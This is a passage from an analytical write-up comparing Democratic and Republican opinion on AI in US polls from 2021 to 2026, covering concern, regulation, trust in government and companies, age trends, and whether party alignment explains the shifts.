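Other questions, each asked twice, extend the comparison into 2026. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports how many people have "not too much or no confidence" in the government and in companies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports whether people think the government regulates AI too little, too much or about the right amount, and whether they expect AI to have a positive or negative effect on the country over ten years.

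| Answer | When | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| | February 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| | February 2026 | 65% | 53% |
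| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | February–March 2026 | 45% | 38% |
| | June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% |

The largest reversal, a swing of 29 points, was in confidence in the government. It could have happened without anyone changing their mind about AI, because Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, and people usually have more faith in a government run by their own party. Confidence in companies is more informative, since elections don't replace their managers. The parties had equal confidence in companies in 2024 but were 12 points apart in 2026.

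The parties differ by 22 points over regulation but by only five points over how much harm they expect from AI. With samples of this size, only the smaller gap could be chance. Most of the disagreement about regulation must therefore come from something other than expected harm, such as people's general view of government.

In three polls from autumn 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing "too fast". The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more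 data centers* reports an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, in which 63 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans called AI bad for society.

A partisan gap has opened in the opposite direction from the gap of 2023. But these polls asked new questions, so part of the change may come from the wording. McClain and Park break down Pew's 2026 figures by age but not by party, so they don't show whether the parties have diverged on the question Pew has asked since 2021.

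### Where the parties agree

The gap between the parties depends heavily on the subject. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports a poll by AIPI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The poll's questions may have encouraged agreement.

| Answer, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 66% | 36% | The Pulse of NH |
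| Negative impact on the environment | 58% | 37% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |
| Negative impact on jobs | 66% | 50% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Negative impact on privacy | 74% | 65% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Require a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | Tech.co |
| Do not build AI until people can control it | 84% | 83% | Tech.co |
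| Positive impact on medical research | 57% | 57% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The parties differ most on inequality and the environment, which divided them long before AI did. They hardly differ on off switches or medical research. Someone who already worries about inequality has a reason to worry that AI will increase it, so this pattern could come from each person's own values. It could also come from party supporters applying a familiar party position to a new subject. Because the pattern follows existing divisions, it does not show which of these happened.

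People who share a fear of AI disagree about whether to slow it down. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll of September 2026 in which 63 per cent saw "a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity". Yet respondents were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. In a Fox News (2026) poll in May, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. The worried bundle combines fear of catastrophe with support for a slowdown, but for many voters the wish to stay ahead of China outweighs the fear.

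Party gaps of this size can produce only weak correlations between beliefs. In a sample with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the 16-point gap on extinction corresponds to a correlation of 0.17 between party and that belief, and the gap on whether AI is bad for society to one of 0.16. If party were the only link between the two beliefs, they would correlate at about 0.03 (0.17 × 0.16). Even the two widest gaps on risk, 30 points on inequality and 24 on whether the risks are very serious, would produce a correlation of only 0.07. If fear of extinction and a low opinion of AI turn out to be strongly correlated among the public, party cannot be the main reason.

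### Did the parties follow their leaders?

Most of the rise in Democrats' concern came too early to be a reaction to Trump's return to office. According to Anderson and Bishop, their concern rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023, under Biden, and another five points by 2025. ChatGPT appeared in those first two years, and concern also rose among Americans as a whole.

The fall in Republicans' concern is a better candidate for social influence. It happened sometime between 2023 and June 2025, a period that includes Trump's election campaign and his first months back in office. The Washington Times (2026) connects the change in opinion to the administration's support for deregulation and building AI infrastructure. In the Axios Harris poll it reports, 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. A Fox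 News poll of December 2025 found that 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. The rise was ten points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so it must have been less than seven points among Republicans.

We would expect this timing if Republicans were following their leader. We would also expect it if they reasoned that they could worry less about AI because they trusted the new government to handle it. None of these polls recorded what respondents had heard Trump say, and none followed the same people through the change.

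It is also hard to tell how the statements made in autumn 2026 affected public opinion. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and resisted a slowdown, while the heads of several AI companies have asked for one. But the Annenberg survey had already found a wide partisan gap over regulation that spring, and measuring the effect of the autumn's statements would require the same question just before and just after them. The only available comparison seems to be between Annenberg's summer survey, in which 41 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans expected a negative impact, and the October poll that found a 16-point gap. This comparison is misleading because about a third of respondents chose a middle answer in the summer survey, while the October poll reported hardly anyone in the middle.

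If Republicans take their views from Trump, they do so only partly, since about half still say AI is developing too fast. The parties' positions are also unclear to many voters. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51 per cent chose the Democrats and 46 per cent the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. In the multiple-worlds experiment, by contrast, participants saw which party leaned towards each statement.

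### Opinions that moved together and opinions that did not

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer of 2026, which allows a rough version of the second test. Over those four months, their opposition to new data centers in their own area rose by 12.5 percentage points. The share expecting AI to harm the country fell by 1.4 points, and the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4, both within the margin of error. Opposition to data centers grew in both parties, from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. But people can object to a data center because of noise or electricity bills, so even a careful reasoner could have turned against data centers without changing their other views.

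Pew's figures by age suggest a closer connection between fear for jobs and concern about AI. The table shows the change from 2024 to 2026 in the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and in the share who are more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
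| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

Age groups whose fear for jobs grew more also grew more concerned about AI in general. With four groups, the two rankings would match exactly by chance one time in 24. Reasoning from one belief to the other would produce this pattern, because losing jobs is a reason to be concerned. McClain and Park note that job loss was already among the main reasons people gave in 2021. But young people also hear the same news and talk mostly to one another, which could have moved both opinions at once.

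### Other countries

The first test is whether concern about AI goes with the left in some countries and with the right in others. These polls can't answer that, because all the breakdowns by party above are American. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed, but the level of concern in a country does not show which side of politics is more worried there.

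The nearest substitute for comparing countries is comparing the United States at two times. Concern about AI was higher on the right in 2023 but higher on the left on several measures in 2026. If the content of the issue or each side's lasting values determined which side worried more, the sides should not have switched. The switch favours social alignment as the explanation for the public's beliefs, though less strongly than a difference between countries would, because AI itself changed over those three years.

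The American figures also suggest how comparisons between countries could mislead. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. If people worry more when they distrust whoever is in charge, the left will be more concerned under right-wing governments and the right under left-wing ones. The link between politics and concern would then change direction from country to country even if people did not copy each other's views, so researchers would need to compare countries with governments on the same side of politics.
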